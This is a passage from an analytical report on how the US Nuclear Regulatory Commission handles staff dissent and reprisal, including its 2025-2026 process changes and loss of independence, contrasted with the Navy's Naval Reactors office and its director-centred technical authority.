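Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that about ten or fewer of the thousands of decisions the agency makes each year lead to formal dissent. He said those cases could slow the work down significantly and that many were not very important for safety. Apart from the screening, the NRC expects to save time by not reviewing the same issue twice and by letting reviewers work on a dissent full-time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. This last change is the best part of the NRC's case, because a panel member who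 can give a dissent only a few hours a week makes the review longer but no more thorough. Removing other duties can therefore reduce d without changing q.

Some former NRC officials agree that the old program was too slow. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop for former commissioners, managers and staff held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster licensing. Participants said that DPOs sometimes took years and drew people away from more important safety work, though some filers only wanted their view on record. They did not want to abolish the program, and one former branch chief said that many significant concerns might never have received attention without it.

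A quick decision can also help dissenters. A ruling 21 business days after Pruett filed his first DPO would have come in late January 2017, about two weeks before the repair ended. If it had gone in his favour, it could still have shut the reactor down.

Rating a DPO's significance before any reviewer has examined it is difficult because the dissenter is often disputing the size of the risk. One former commissioner at the workshop remarked that "risk is in the eye of the beholder". A screener will probably use the agency's existing analysis, because there is nothing else to use. At Palo Verde that could have meant the owner's risk figures, which the panel later criticised, and a low rating would have ended the case before a panel could see the problem. A screener might well have rated Pruett's complaint higher, since the breakdown was serious enough for the NRC to send a special inspection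 team, but a less visible error in a calculation would lack that evidence of its seriousness.

Screeners could reduce prejudgement by asking only how serious the consequences would be if the dissenter were right, and leaving reviewers to decide whether they are. This would still screen out disputes that could not hurt anyone. But it would also encourage dissenters to describe the worst accident they could think of, so some prejudgement would remain because screeners would have to decide whether the claim was plausible.

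Under the 2025 plan, a dissenter who thinks the rating is wrong cannot appeal. The NRC defended this by noting that employees had filed 63 DPOs since 2008 and appealed 25 of them, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. This may mean that the first decisions were usually right, or that appeals were poor at finding mistakes because they did not require a new technical review. Appeals can also be worthwhile when only one in 25 succeeds. In the calculation above, it was worth waiting more than three weeks for a review, although the dissenter was right and the review showed it only one time in 40. An appeal against a DPO ruling did not even delay the decision.

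Before introducing the revision, the NRC tried the new process on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days, about 87% less than the old average. Both were non-concurrences, so they provide little evidence about whether a DPO panel can do its work in 21 days. The trial also measured only speed. To find out whether quick reviews miss more, the NRC could ask different reviewers to re-examine a sample of closed cases without telling them the original ratings. With ten or fewer cases a year, collecting enough would take several years.

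## What happened to NRC staff who dissented, and to their arguments

The NRC knows roughly how many employees have filed formal dissents, but much less about what those dissents changed. In 2000 its inspector general could not find an accurate list of differing professional opinions (DPOs). The 2002 reviewers read 47 case files from about seven years, most of them from the informal first step that the agency later abolished. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, or two or three a year. Managers had decided 24 of them, and one filer had withdrawn. By July 2025 the agency had counted 63 since 2008, or three to four a year.

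Non-concurrences seem to be more common than DPOs. The NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, and no more than ten DPOs in any year. Mike King gave Nuclear News a recent figure of about ten or fewer a year for both procedures combined. That is about one formal dissent a year, or fewer, for every 300 of the agency's roughly 3,000 employees.

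### What the dissents changed

The NRC sometimes changed its decision in response to a dissent. The 2002 reviewers recommended special awards for two of the 47 filers because their dissents had led to better regulatory decisions. That is about 4%, but it is a minimum. The NRC had asked the reviewers to look for people whose contributions had gone unrewarded, so they set aside six filers who had already been recognised, without saying how many of the six had changed a decision. They also thought five others deserved letters of commendation. In all, the reviewers considered the contributions of 13 filers (28%) worth recognising.

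In other cases the agency rejected the main argument but acted on part of the concern, or promised to. The Palo Verde panel, for example, backed the approvals but suggested clearer guidance. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General described a similar case, in which a panel had rejected an employee's technical claim about an NRC program but found flaws in how the program worked and recommended improvements. The office director agreed and sent the recommendations to the responsible division, whose director ignored them. In another case, the NRC had still not decided how to carry out the resolution of a DPO six years after closing it. A count based only on written rulings would record both cases as partial successes for the dissenters.

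The remaining dissents went on file and changed nothing. NRC managers have defended this result. In 2000 the executive director, William Travers, wrote that the program was about "disclosure, not about consensus", and that the NRC should judge it by whether disclosure was accurate, complete and timely. John Harrison, a performance specialist at the agency, interviewed senior managers for a later review. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), he reports that they largely agreed they would keep both procedures even if dissent never changed a decision, because staff would still get a formal answer.

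A recorded dissent can matter later if someone else reads it. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman for the non-concurrences that NRC staff had filed, because the committee was concerned that the agency might not have assessed the combined effects of its many rule changes. But an engineer who warns that a flood wall is too low wants a higher wall, and a program that only has to disclose disagreement could meet its goal even if the agency acted on none of the valid warnings.

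Harrison used a stricter test. He wrote that the NRC must avoid cases where an employee with a sound objection keeps quiet, or files it and the process fails to change the decision. He could not tell how often either happened. His project gathered more than 400 complaints about the two procedures, and the NRC's tracking data could confirm only the ones about delay. Filers mostly complained that the procedures did not work well, while the managers who ruled on their cases mostly complained about the effort involved. He recommended that the agency track which dissents "made a positive difference". Eighteen years earlier, the inspector general had asked it to track resolutions and follow-up work.

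### Why a low success rate proves little

Suppose the NRC did publish a success rate and it was 4%. That could mean that the agency ignores its engineers or that most of their objections are wrong. The rate depends on three quantities:

success rate = b × s + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of dissents that are correct, s is the share of correct dissents that the agency upholds, and f is the share of mistaken dissents that it upholds. The invented figures below give two very different agencies the same rate.

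| | Correct dissents (b) | Correct ones upheld (s) | Mistaken ones upheld (f) | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency A | 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Agency B | 40% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

Agency A makes no mistakes, while Agency B rejects 36 valid warnings out of every 100 dissents it receives.

Nobody knows b for the NRC, and what happens before filing affects it. If colleagues fix obvious errors informally, only the doubtful cases reach a panel, and a low success rate is a healthy sign. Harrison noted that nobody can measure how many disagreements end that way. Fear also affects who files. Filers told the inspector general's auditors that people close to retirement were more willing to take the risk, and one long-serving employee who was not afraid for himself had advised a newer colleague against filing. Harrison also pointed out that the number of filings can rise or fall for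 good reasons or bad ones.

A useful comparison would have a second set of reviewers judge the same cases without knowing the first ruling or working for anyone with a stake in it. If they found merit in many of the dissents the agency had rejected, s would be low and the process would look unfair. If they mostly agreed with the agency, the dissents' low success rate would be reassuring.

The inspector general's 2000 audit contains one unplanned comparison of this kind. A panel whose members all reported to a director who disagreed with the dissenter ruled against the dissent. The employee took the case to the second stage, where a panel from outside that director's staff reversed the ruling. One case proves little, and the second panel could build on the first one's work. But when the NRC abolished the second-stage panel, it lost even this occasional check on whether a panel's independence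 affects its decision.

### How dissenters said they were treated

For the 2000 report, auditors interviewed 59 people who had taken part in the program, including 27 filers. Sixteen of the filers believed that some form of retaliation follows a filing. Eighteen of the 59 described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or career damage.

Not all of those 30 were retaliation in the usual sense. Thirteen were things that happened to the filer, such as a worse appraisal, removal from their field of expertise, an investigation, or the loss of training or job opportunities. Twelve concerned the handling of the case, such as a late decision or a panel that skipped some of the issues. The other five included a lack of support from managers and the publication of a filer's name. The auditors reported these as the filers' perceptions and did not establish why managers had acted as they did.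 Only nine of the 27 filers thought the agency had directly addressed their issues, yet 18 said they would file again.

Two surveys from the following decade seem to contradict each other. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been understood and treated fairly, and six had received an award. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported much worse experiences among people who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt shut out of work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

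One reason for the gap is that the first survey left out people who had quit, including anyone the experience had driven out. The second survey probably concerned non-concurrences, which the NRC was assessing at the time. That procedure may cause more bad feeling because no outside panel takes part. Both groups were small, so a few people could have changed either result substantially.

In a 2010 audit of non-concurrence, the inspector general confirmed that several filers had received a lower performance score for the rating period right after they objected, but could not show that the objection was the cause. Finding out would require comparing filers with colleagues in similar jobs who had not filed. A few lower scores among filers would mean little if a fifth of all staff get one in a normal year, but a rate twice that of their colleagues would be hard to explain away.

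### The 2018 study and the staff surveys

The NRC's most thorough study of reprisal came from the office that runs its dissent program. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for years, wrote the study shortly before she retired. The agency circulated it internally in January 2018 and released it, with parts redacted, in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Pedersen drew on a focus group from several offices and the staff union, two decades of staff surveys, two anonymous surveys of filers, and the agency's own records of complaints. Many filers believed that they had suffered for dissenting. The NRC redacted the exact figures because the groups were so small that readers might have identified people.

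The surveys of all staff show a large improvement that later stalled.

| Statement | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% (2015) |
| Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% (2015) |
| I can raise concerns without negative consequences | 65% (2016) | 69% (2017) |

In the 2015 survey, a fifth of NRC employees had heard within the past year of someone getting a negative reaction for a differing view. About a third thought that using the formal procedures harmed a career, and half did not know. Neither measure had changed significantly since 2009. About 62% were willing to use the procedures and about 15% were not, and most of those unwilling said it was because they feared the consequences.

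Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought that the NRC would not accept such results from a company it regulates. When plant workers report that they are afraid to speak, the NRC warns the owner of a possible "chilled work environment", according to the group's *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). After workers found severe corrosion in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, the NRC kept the reactor shut until the spring of 2004, partly because of the plant's safety culture. In the group's *Fission Stories #194*, Lochbaum compared a survey of Davis-Besse's workers with the inspector general's 2012 survey of NRC staff. At the plant, 70% felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the dissent procedures.

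The questions differ, since an employee may be happy to talk to a manager but reluctant to file a formal objection. Lochbaum also counted undecided staff as distrusting the agency. But the comparison shows that the NRC tolerated among its own staff about the level of reluctance that it had treated as a safety problem at Davis-Besse, although the reactor there was also badly corroded.

Pedersen was more cautious than Lochbaum. She concluded that fear of reprisal might be keeping staff quiet, but that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a chilled work environment at the NRC. The surveys of all staff had never asked employees whether they had experienced reprisal, and the agency had no central record of complaints. When she asked the offices that might have received any, they reported what appeared to be five in three years, and she could not rule out double counting. So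 few complaints might mean that reprisal was rare, or that victims expected nothing good to come of reporting it. Pedersen suspected that fear and distrust of the process kept some victims from reporting.

The executive director decided to act on seven of the study's nine proposals. In 2019 the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* listed a month-long awareness campaign, training for supervisors, and plans for a neutral fact-finder to look into complaints of retaliation. Staff had also proposed new questions about reprisal for the inspector general's next survey, which had been delayed from fiscal year 2019 to 2020. The survey results above predate the 2026 revision.

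### Proving reprisal

The NRC's directives forbid reprisal against anyone who uses the Open Door Policy, files a non-concurrence or submits a DPO. Pedersen's definition of reprisal included harassment by colleagues as well as a manager's decision to lower a rating, refuse a promotion or move someone to a lesser job. The union contract bars retaliation too, and employees it covers can file a grievance. Other employees have a separate grievance procedure. Any employee can also go to the inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel.

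The NRC's rules for handling complaints set out what an employee has to show before the matter warrants further investigation. There must be facts suggesting that:

1. the employee did something protected, such as raising a differing view;
2. someone then took an adverse action against them;
3. the people responsible knew about the protected activity;
4. that activity was at least part of the reason.

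A formal filing helps with the first and third points because it leaves a dated document that the supervisor has usually seen. An employee who keeps their name confidential is harder to punish but may struggle to prove that the manager knew who filed. The second point is easy to show when a rating is lowered and much harder to show when invitations to meetings gradually stop.

Employees who allege retaliation usually find the reason for the action hardest to prove, since a manager can nearly always name another one. Federal whistleblower law lets them use timing as evidence of the reason if the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

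But the law protects a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes the information shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who thinks a flood estimate is a few feet too low might not be protected, though the NRC's own rules would still apply.

Pedersen found other gaps. The Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns, but it was unclear whether NRC staff could use it. The Labor Department office that investigates such complaints indicated in its guidance that it probably could not pursue one against a federal agency, and in 2017 the NRC removed the Act from its staff training. The NRC's anti-harassment policy covered harassment over race or sex, for example, but not over a technical opinion. The inspector general could refer a complaint back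 to the managers it concerned.

### Two disputes that went outside the procedure

On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the switchyard of the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois, and a reactor lost one of the three phases of its grid power. Large safety motors need all three. The plant's protective relays did not detect the fault, so they did not disconnect the grid or start the emergency diesel generators. Motors shut down automatically. About eight minutes later, the operators worked out the problem and disconnected the grid by hand. That summer the NRC asked other plant owners whether their plants had the same weakness, and most did.

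Four years later, seven of the NRC's own electrical engineers petitioned the agency to order the owners to fix it or shut their reactors down. They used section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, which lets anyone request enforcement action and which outside groups normally use. A DPO would have been a poor fit because they were objecting to the agency's failure to act rather than a position it had adopted. A petition is also public and asks for an order, which a DPO panel cannot issue.

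The engineers got only part of what they wanted. The industry had promised in 2013 to install protection against the fault, and in 2017 the commissioners chose to rely on that promise and have inspectors check the work. Plants therefore addressed the fault without the legal requirement the engineers had asked for. Because the industry's promise came before the petition, it is hard to say what the petition added, beyond making it more awkward to neglect the work.

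The second dispute concerned the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which stands downstream of the Jocassee Dam. Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer, had led a 2011 study of how upstream dam failures would affect nuclear plants. The agency published it in March 2012 with parts removed on security grounds. That September, Perkins told the inspector general that the NRC had misused the security label to hide safety information from the public. A few days later, Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, wrote to the agency's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and copied members of Congress. He argued that the NRC had known for years that a dam failure could flood Oconee and disable the equipment that cools its reactors, and had left the problem unresolved.

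Perkins alleged concealment, which was a matter for the inspector general and not for the DPO program. Criscione's complaint was partly technical, but he also objected to secrecy, and a DPO would have led to another internal file. The NRC had a real argument for secrecy, since a detailed account of how to flood a reactor could help a saboteur. But secrecy also allowed the agency to hide an embarrassing delay, and outsiders could not judge which motive mattered more without seeing the material it had removed.

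The inspector general's office then investigated Criscione for sending out restricted documents and referred the case to federal prosecutors, who declined to charge him. The NRC had obtained interim flood safeguards at Oconee in 2010, and in March 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, it told every US plant to recalculate its flood hazard. Both steps came before the letters, so the letters' clearest effect was to let people outside the NRC join the argument about the dam.

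## Naval Reactors: technical authority outside the operating chain of command

The NRC's engineers assess reactors that other organisations run, but the US Navy operates its own, so it needed another way to keep commanders' deadlines from determining safety decisions. It gave the technical decisions to an office called Naval Reactors, which belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. A fleet commander decides where a submarine goes, but the crew runs the reactor within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

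Much of what outsiders know about the office comes from two studies published in the summer of 2003, after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. NASA (2003) compared its safety arrangements with the Navy's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) presented Naval Reactors as an example for NASA to learn from.

### Rickover's two posts

After the Second World War the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a group of younger officers to learn nuclear engineering from the people who had built the atomic bomb. He came to want a nuclear submarine, but many of his superiors cared more about putting nuclear weapons on aircraft carriers. According to the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), written by a submariner who helped him at the time, Rickover bypassed some of his superiors and got a supporting directive from Admiral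 Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations.

In 1946 Congress gave control of reactors and their fuel to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the Navy could not build a reactor by itself. The two organisations solved this by giving Rickover a post in each, and by 1949 he headed both the Navy's nuclear power branch and the AEC's naval reactors branch.

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as an AEC official. He could use the money and laboratories of both organisations, and an admiral who wanted to stop him controlled only his Navy work. He also dealt directly with Congress, which the foreword calls the real source of his power.

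In 1953 the Navy passed Rickover over for promotion to admiral, which would have forced him to retire after thirty years' service. The Senate, which must confirm naval promotions and usually does so as a formality, held up that year's whole list of new admirals. The Navy secretary, Robert Anderson, then ordered a special selection board, and Rickover was promoted. He ran the program for 34 years, until a later Navy secretary removed him in 1982, when he was 82.

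### One director for two departments

On 1 February 1982 President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices". Its text appears in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. A single director heads the program in both the Navy and Energy departments. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The secretaries of the Navy and Energy appoint the director with the president's approval.

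The director reports to the chief of naval operations, but can go straight to the secretary of the Navy or the secretary of Energy about naval reactors. The director is responsible for the reactors from research and design through construction, operation and repair to disposal. This includes setting and enforcing safety standards, and having a say in choosing the people who operate the reactors.

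The director's term is eight years. CAIB called that a minimum, which is not quite right, because the Navy and energy secretaries can agree to end it early, and the order does not require them to give a reason. A Navy secretary annoyed by a director's refusal would have to persuade the energy secretary, who has no ships waiting. This is a real obstacle, though both secretaries work for the president.

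A president can normally revoke an executive order alone, but in 1984 Congress passed a law keeping this one in force until another law changes it. In 1999 Congress moved the Energy Department's half of the program into the new National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is also responsible for nuclear weapons, and again kept the order in force, apart from changes specified in the new law.

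The order also makes the director responsible for procurement and financial management, so technical authority at Naval Reactors is not entirely separate from cost and schedule. CAIB praised the Navy for separating technical authority from program management. Yet NASA found that Naval Reactors had "total programmatic and safety responsibility" and provided its own program managers, and argued that this kept budget and schedule pressure away from reactor safety. Both descriptions can be true, because officials elsewhere in the Navy who want a ship finished cannot relax a reactor requirement, while the director answers for both the cost and the safety of the plant. Rickover defended concentrating responsibility in this way, arguing that unless you could point to the one person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible.

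### How a change gets approved

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at its Washington headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director. Most looked after a technical area such as valves, electrical systems or reactor physics, while project officers looked after particular ships. The section heads generally had no more than two technical levels below them.

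NASA described how these people handle a proposed change. If an engineer at the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory, one of two government laboratories that work only for the program, wants to alter a pump, the steps are roughly these:

1. Experts in every related field at the laboratory review the proposal, and the laboratory sends headquarters a written recommendation. Its staff may not get headquarters to agree beforehand, so that headquarters receives an independent opinion.
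2. If someone at the laboratory disagrees, the recommendation must include the dissent and the reasons for not following it. When the dissent concerns reactor safety, staff must discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.
3. An engineer at headquarters collects comments, often questions the laboratory again, and writes a reply approving or rejecting the change.
4. The reply goes to every section with an interest in it. For a pump these would include the component and fluid systems sections and the ship's project officer, and perhaps the specialists in materials or reactor safety. The director gets a pink copy and can put the letter on hold.
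5. Each reviewer must be satisfied that the change is sound in their own field and suitable overall.
6. If the engineers cannot agree, their section heads try. If that fails too, those who disagree write a dissent, and the director discusses it with them before ordering more analysis or deciding.

Nobody may act on an email, and staff must confirm in writing any official information they exchange by telephone. An author who substantially changes the letter must go back to the people who have already agreed to it. Sailors on shore duty review changes that affect how crews operate the plant. The laboratories are also expected to object to the final reply if they think headquarters has made a technical mistake.

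Unlike a differing professional opinion at the NRC, an unresolved objection at Naval Reactors reaches the most senior official before the letter goes out. This works only if few disputes get that far, because otherwise the director would spend too much time settling minor technical disagreements.

The director also gets information without going through section heads. The field offices at shipyards and laboratories belong to headquarters, and in 2003 their heads and technical assistants wrote to the director every two weeks. Contractors' general managers did the same, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote every quarter, or monthly while their ships were in maintenance. In Rickover's day, people at shipyards and factories called his representatives "Rickover's spies". Ships must also report faults, even small ones, and the director gets a copy of each report.

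The laboratories and the main procurement contractor earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they had none to lose by reporting a problem that would delay the work. However, contractors with only one important customer still have reason to please that customer.

Three senior staff and then the director interview each candidate for an engineering job at headquarters. The director also decides which officers may operate reactors in the fleet. New engineers spend six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis. They commit to five years, after which the office invites only the best to stay. Many remain for decades, so the engineer who approves a design may still be there if it later causes problems.

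### Minority opinions and the people who hold them

Most dissent procedures begin when somebody objects. At Naval Reactors, CAIB reported, management must also make sure that a question gets a thorough and critical examination when no one offers a minority opinion. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions about an important decision. Rickover had wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they did not hold, and to do it on paper, where weak points are harder to hide.

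The program teaches this with the Challenger launch decision. Between 1996 and 2003, more than 5,000 of its people attended a seminar on the accident run by the Knolls laboratory, Bettis's counterpart in New York State. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003 and heard that managers must seek out minority opinions. If Thiokol's managers had followed this rule in 1986, one of them would have had to make the engineers' case during the caucus after the engineers stopped arguing.

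The evidence that Naval Reactors follows its own rule is weaker than the praise suggests. A senior Naval Reactors official signed NASA's report to confirm that he had helped develop and check its description of his office. The Naval Reactors Historical Association lists five people from the program on the support team for the Columbia board, and at least one of the five worked at headquarters at the time. People from the program know how the office works, but they may also be proud of it. Neither study reports how many written dissents reached the director, or how often the dissenter won.

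Executive Order 12344 shields the director from other officials but contains nothing about dissent, and engineers depend on the director. An engineer who disagrees can withhold concurrence, write a dissent and expect the director to hear it, which is faster than any process the NRC offers. But no panel from outside the office reviews the argument, and the dissenter has no further appeal within the program. The section responsible for reactor safety has no veto, and its disputes also go to the director. Most technical requirements are classified, so an engineer cannot take the argument to the press or the public the way the NRC engineers did when they petitioned over the fault at Byron.

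Accounts of Rickover, the first director, show how much the director's character matters. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, he said he enjoyed professional argument, but there was "only one ultimate authority", and anyone slow to learn this was likely to lose their job. The foreword describes his interviews with young officers as abusive, and says they seldom touched on nuclear engineering and were meant to establish his dominance. It says contractors feared him because he controlled so much of their income, and that he got rid of every likely successor and took no account of his own failing powers. Hostility is unlikely to explain these criticisms, because the foreword also admires Rickover and says nobody else could have done the job so well, and the Energy Department commissioned the book.

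Bowman had almost the same powers as Rickover but described a different office. In his *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, U.S. Navy* (2003), he told a House committee that individuals were expected to speak up when something seemed wrong. The structure had hardly changed, so much of the difference must come from the director. The order's main correction to Rickover's rule was the director's eight-year term, which limits how long an engineer would have to work under a director who punishes disagreement.

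### The safety record and its rival explanations

By 2003 the nuclear Navy had more than 5,400 reactor-years of experience (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a reactor accident. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* still reports no reactor accident in the program's history, and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, Thresher and Scorpion, but does not count either loss as a reactor accident.

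A record of zero accidents is weaker evidence than it looks. If serious accidents happen at a steady average rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is

P(no accidents) = e^(−r × N)

American commercial reactors had run for roughly 3,000 reactor-years by 2003, with one accident as serious as Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have had about 1.8 such accidents on average in 5,400 reactor-years, with about a 17% chance of having none. So naval reactors could have had a clean record even if they were no safer than commercial ones. With 95% confidence, 5,400 reactor-years without such an accident rule out only rates higher than about one per 1,800 reactor-years.

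Records of small events are more informative because there are many more of them. According to the Energy Department, nobody in the program has received more than 5 rem of radiation in a year since 1968, although this did not become the federal limit until 1994. In recent years, operators' average dose was about a tenth of what the average American gets from natural sources and medicine. These figures come from the program itself, whose staff also write its annual safety reports, such as Mueller, Gang and Petit's *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026), which the director approved. But the Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have done their own surveys of the waters around naval bases, and the Energy Department says they found no discernible effect from the ships.

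Even if naval reactors are safer, the office's authority may not be the reason. The Navy is the only customer and does not have to make a profit from its reactors. By 2003 it had put 27 plant designs into 210 ships under one set of specifications, so a lesson from one ship often applied to others, whereas each commercial plant has its own licensing basis. Warship reactor parts must also withstand battle shock and rapid changes in power, and the crew lives close by, so military needs alone would have produced sturdy reactors.

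Selected and highly trained staff are another explanation, though the office selects and trains them itself, partly under powers in the executive order. Rickover also had a strong personal motive, because he knew that even a small accident could end his career and set back the whole project. He would order finished work torn out on mere suspicion of a defect, which a private company would find hard to afford.

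Secrecy may also make the safety record look better than it is, because outsiders cannot read most of the requirements and so cannot judge how often ships depart from them. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 event reports from the program's land-based prototype reactors and found mostly trivial matters such as blown fuses, but it did not sample reports from ships. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review the safety analyses of new naval designs. A good reputation can also discourage scrutiny. When the NNSA examined its own management for lessons from the Columbia shuttle accident, it left out Naval Reactors because the office already had a "recognized strong safety program".

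One comparison, between a submarine's reactor and the rest of the ship, does favour Naval Reactors. Both had the same customer, the same secrecy and largely the same crew. After Thresher sank, the Navy set up a separate program to prevent flooding, using some ideas from Naval Reactors. The Navy evidently thought it had controlled its reactors better than the rest of the ship, although two losses are too few to prove that it had.

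### What happened to the NRC's independence

Naval Reactors has apparently never had to resist a president who wanted to change how it works. The NRC has faced such a president since 2025. On paper, the NRC's leaders had more protection against dismissal than the director of Naval Reactors.

| | Naval Reactors | NRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | One director with experience in naval nuclear propulsion | Five commissioners, at most three from one party |
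| Appointment | Secretaries of the Navy and Energy, with the president's approval | President, with the Senate's consent |
| Term | Eight years | Five years, staggered |
| Early removal | Both secretaries must agree; no reason required | President, for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Who waits when it refuses | The Navy | Companies that want a licence |

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent regulators to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, dealt only with the NRC. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, it called for faster and cheaper licensing and a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with new rules proposed within 9 months and final within 18.

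In June the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. An official from the administration's cost-cutting unit, DOGE, had reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs already approved by the Department of Energy.

Executive Order 14300 also intervened in technical questions. It directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, and the related duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The order left the answer open, but the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, issued in March 2026, omitted the "as low as is reasonably achievable" phrase and relied on the agency's general radiation standards (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

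The NRC also lost many of the people who would make such judgements. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Roughly a sixth of the staff left, and Crowell said the most experienced had gone. Dissent panels depend on the same senior people, and in 2026 the NRC also gave reviewers less time. The White House proposed a 24% cut to the budget of the inspector general, who investigates complaints of reprisal.

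NRC officials proposed reducing annual inspection hours by 40%, with cuts of 30% for reactor safety and 56% for emergency preparedness, according to an internal document described in Nilsen's CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*. The commissioners had not yet approved the cuts when CNN reported them in March 2026.

The government's case starts from the fact that the NRC makes political choices. Adam Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that Congress and presidents have always influenced the agency through appointments and budgets. He also says it often failed to act. From 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days. When only three commissioners were in office, one could block a decision by not voting. The administration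 wants more electricity, partly for AI data centres, and sees slow licensing as an obstacle.

Independence can protect a bad leader as well as a good one, and the people under a bad leader suffer as a result. Stein's other example, which resembles the complaints about Rickover, is Gregory Jaczko, the NRC's chairman. In 2011 four commissioners wrote to the White House that Jaczko was intimidating the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. President Obama's chief of staff told them to seek outside help and quietly pressed Jaczko to resign, which left the problem in place for seven more months.

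The NRC's managers say that safety standards have not fallen. Jeremy Groom, who was running its reactor office, told staff that the inspections in question "don't yield a lot of safety benefit" because the plants' own practices are good. That may be true, but inspections that find little could also be the reason the plants stay careful. An unnamed NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, thought a reduction could be reasonable if the agency checked its effects afterwards.

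Critics object mainly to who now reviews the rules. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC during the dispute over the Oconee dam, says the United States no longer has an independent regulator. She blames the Fukushima disaster partly on collusion between Japan's government and the plant's owner. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says Trump's orders have "essentially broken" the agency's independence.

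Stein thinks independence from the industry matters more than independence from elected officials. But elected officials can share the industry's interest in building reactors. Trump wants to roughly quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, so the White House now has a construction target as well as a role in approving safety rules. That puts its officials in much the same position as NASA's managers before Challenger, who were responsible for both the launch schedule and safety.

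In an October 2026 rule, for example, the NRC let companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects in their licence applications. Critics feared that this would bypass civilian review. The agency answered that it would still judge every application independently and had revised the rule to clarify that safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Its independence will depend on the remaining staff having the time and confidence to reject another department's results.

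Outsiders may also find it harder to learn that NRC engineers disagreed. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reported that in November the agency stopped requiring its staff to compile a file of documents for licensing hearings, and wrote into its rules the existing practice of leaving out non-public drafts and some internal communications.

Legal protection mattered less for Hanson than it appears from the table. A statute limited his dismissal, but he still lost his job. The director of Naval Reactors has kept an unusual degree of control, even though two secretaries could remove the director without giving a reason. This is probably because the Navy needs what Naval Reactors produces. An accident could keep the Navy's ships out of foreign ports, so an admiral who resents a refusal still has a reason to keep the office strong. A company waiting for an NRC licence, or a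 president who has promised new reactors, gets less from a refusal, because nobody sees the accident it prevents.

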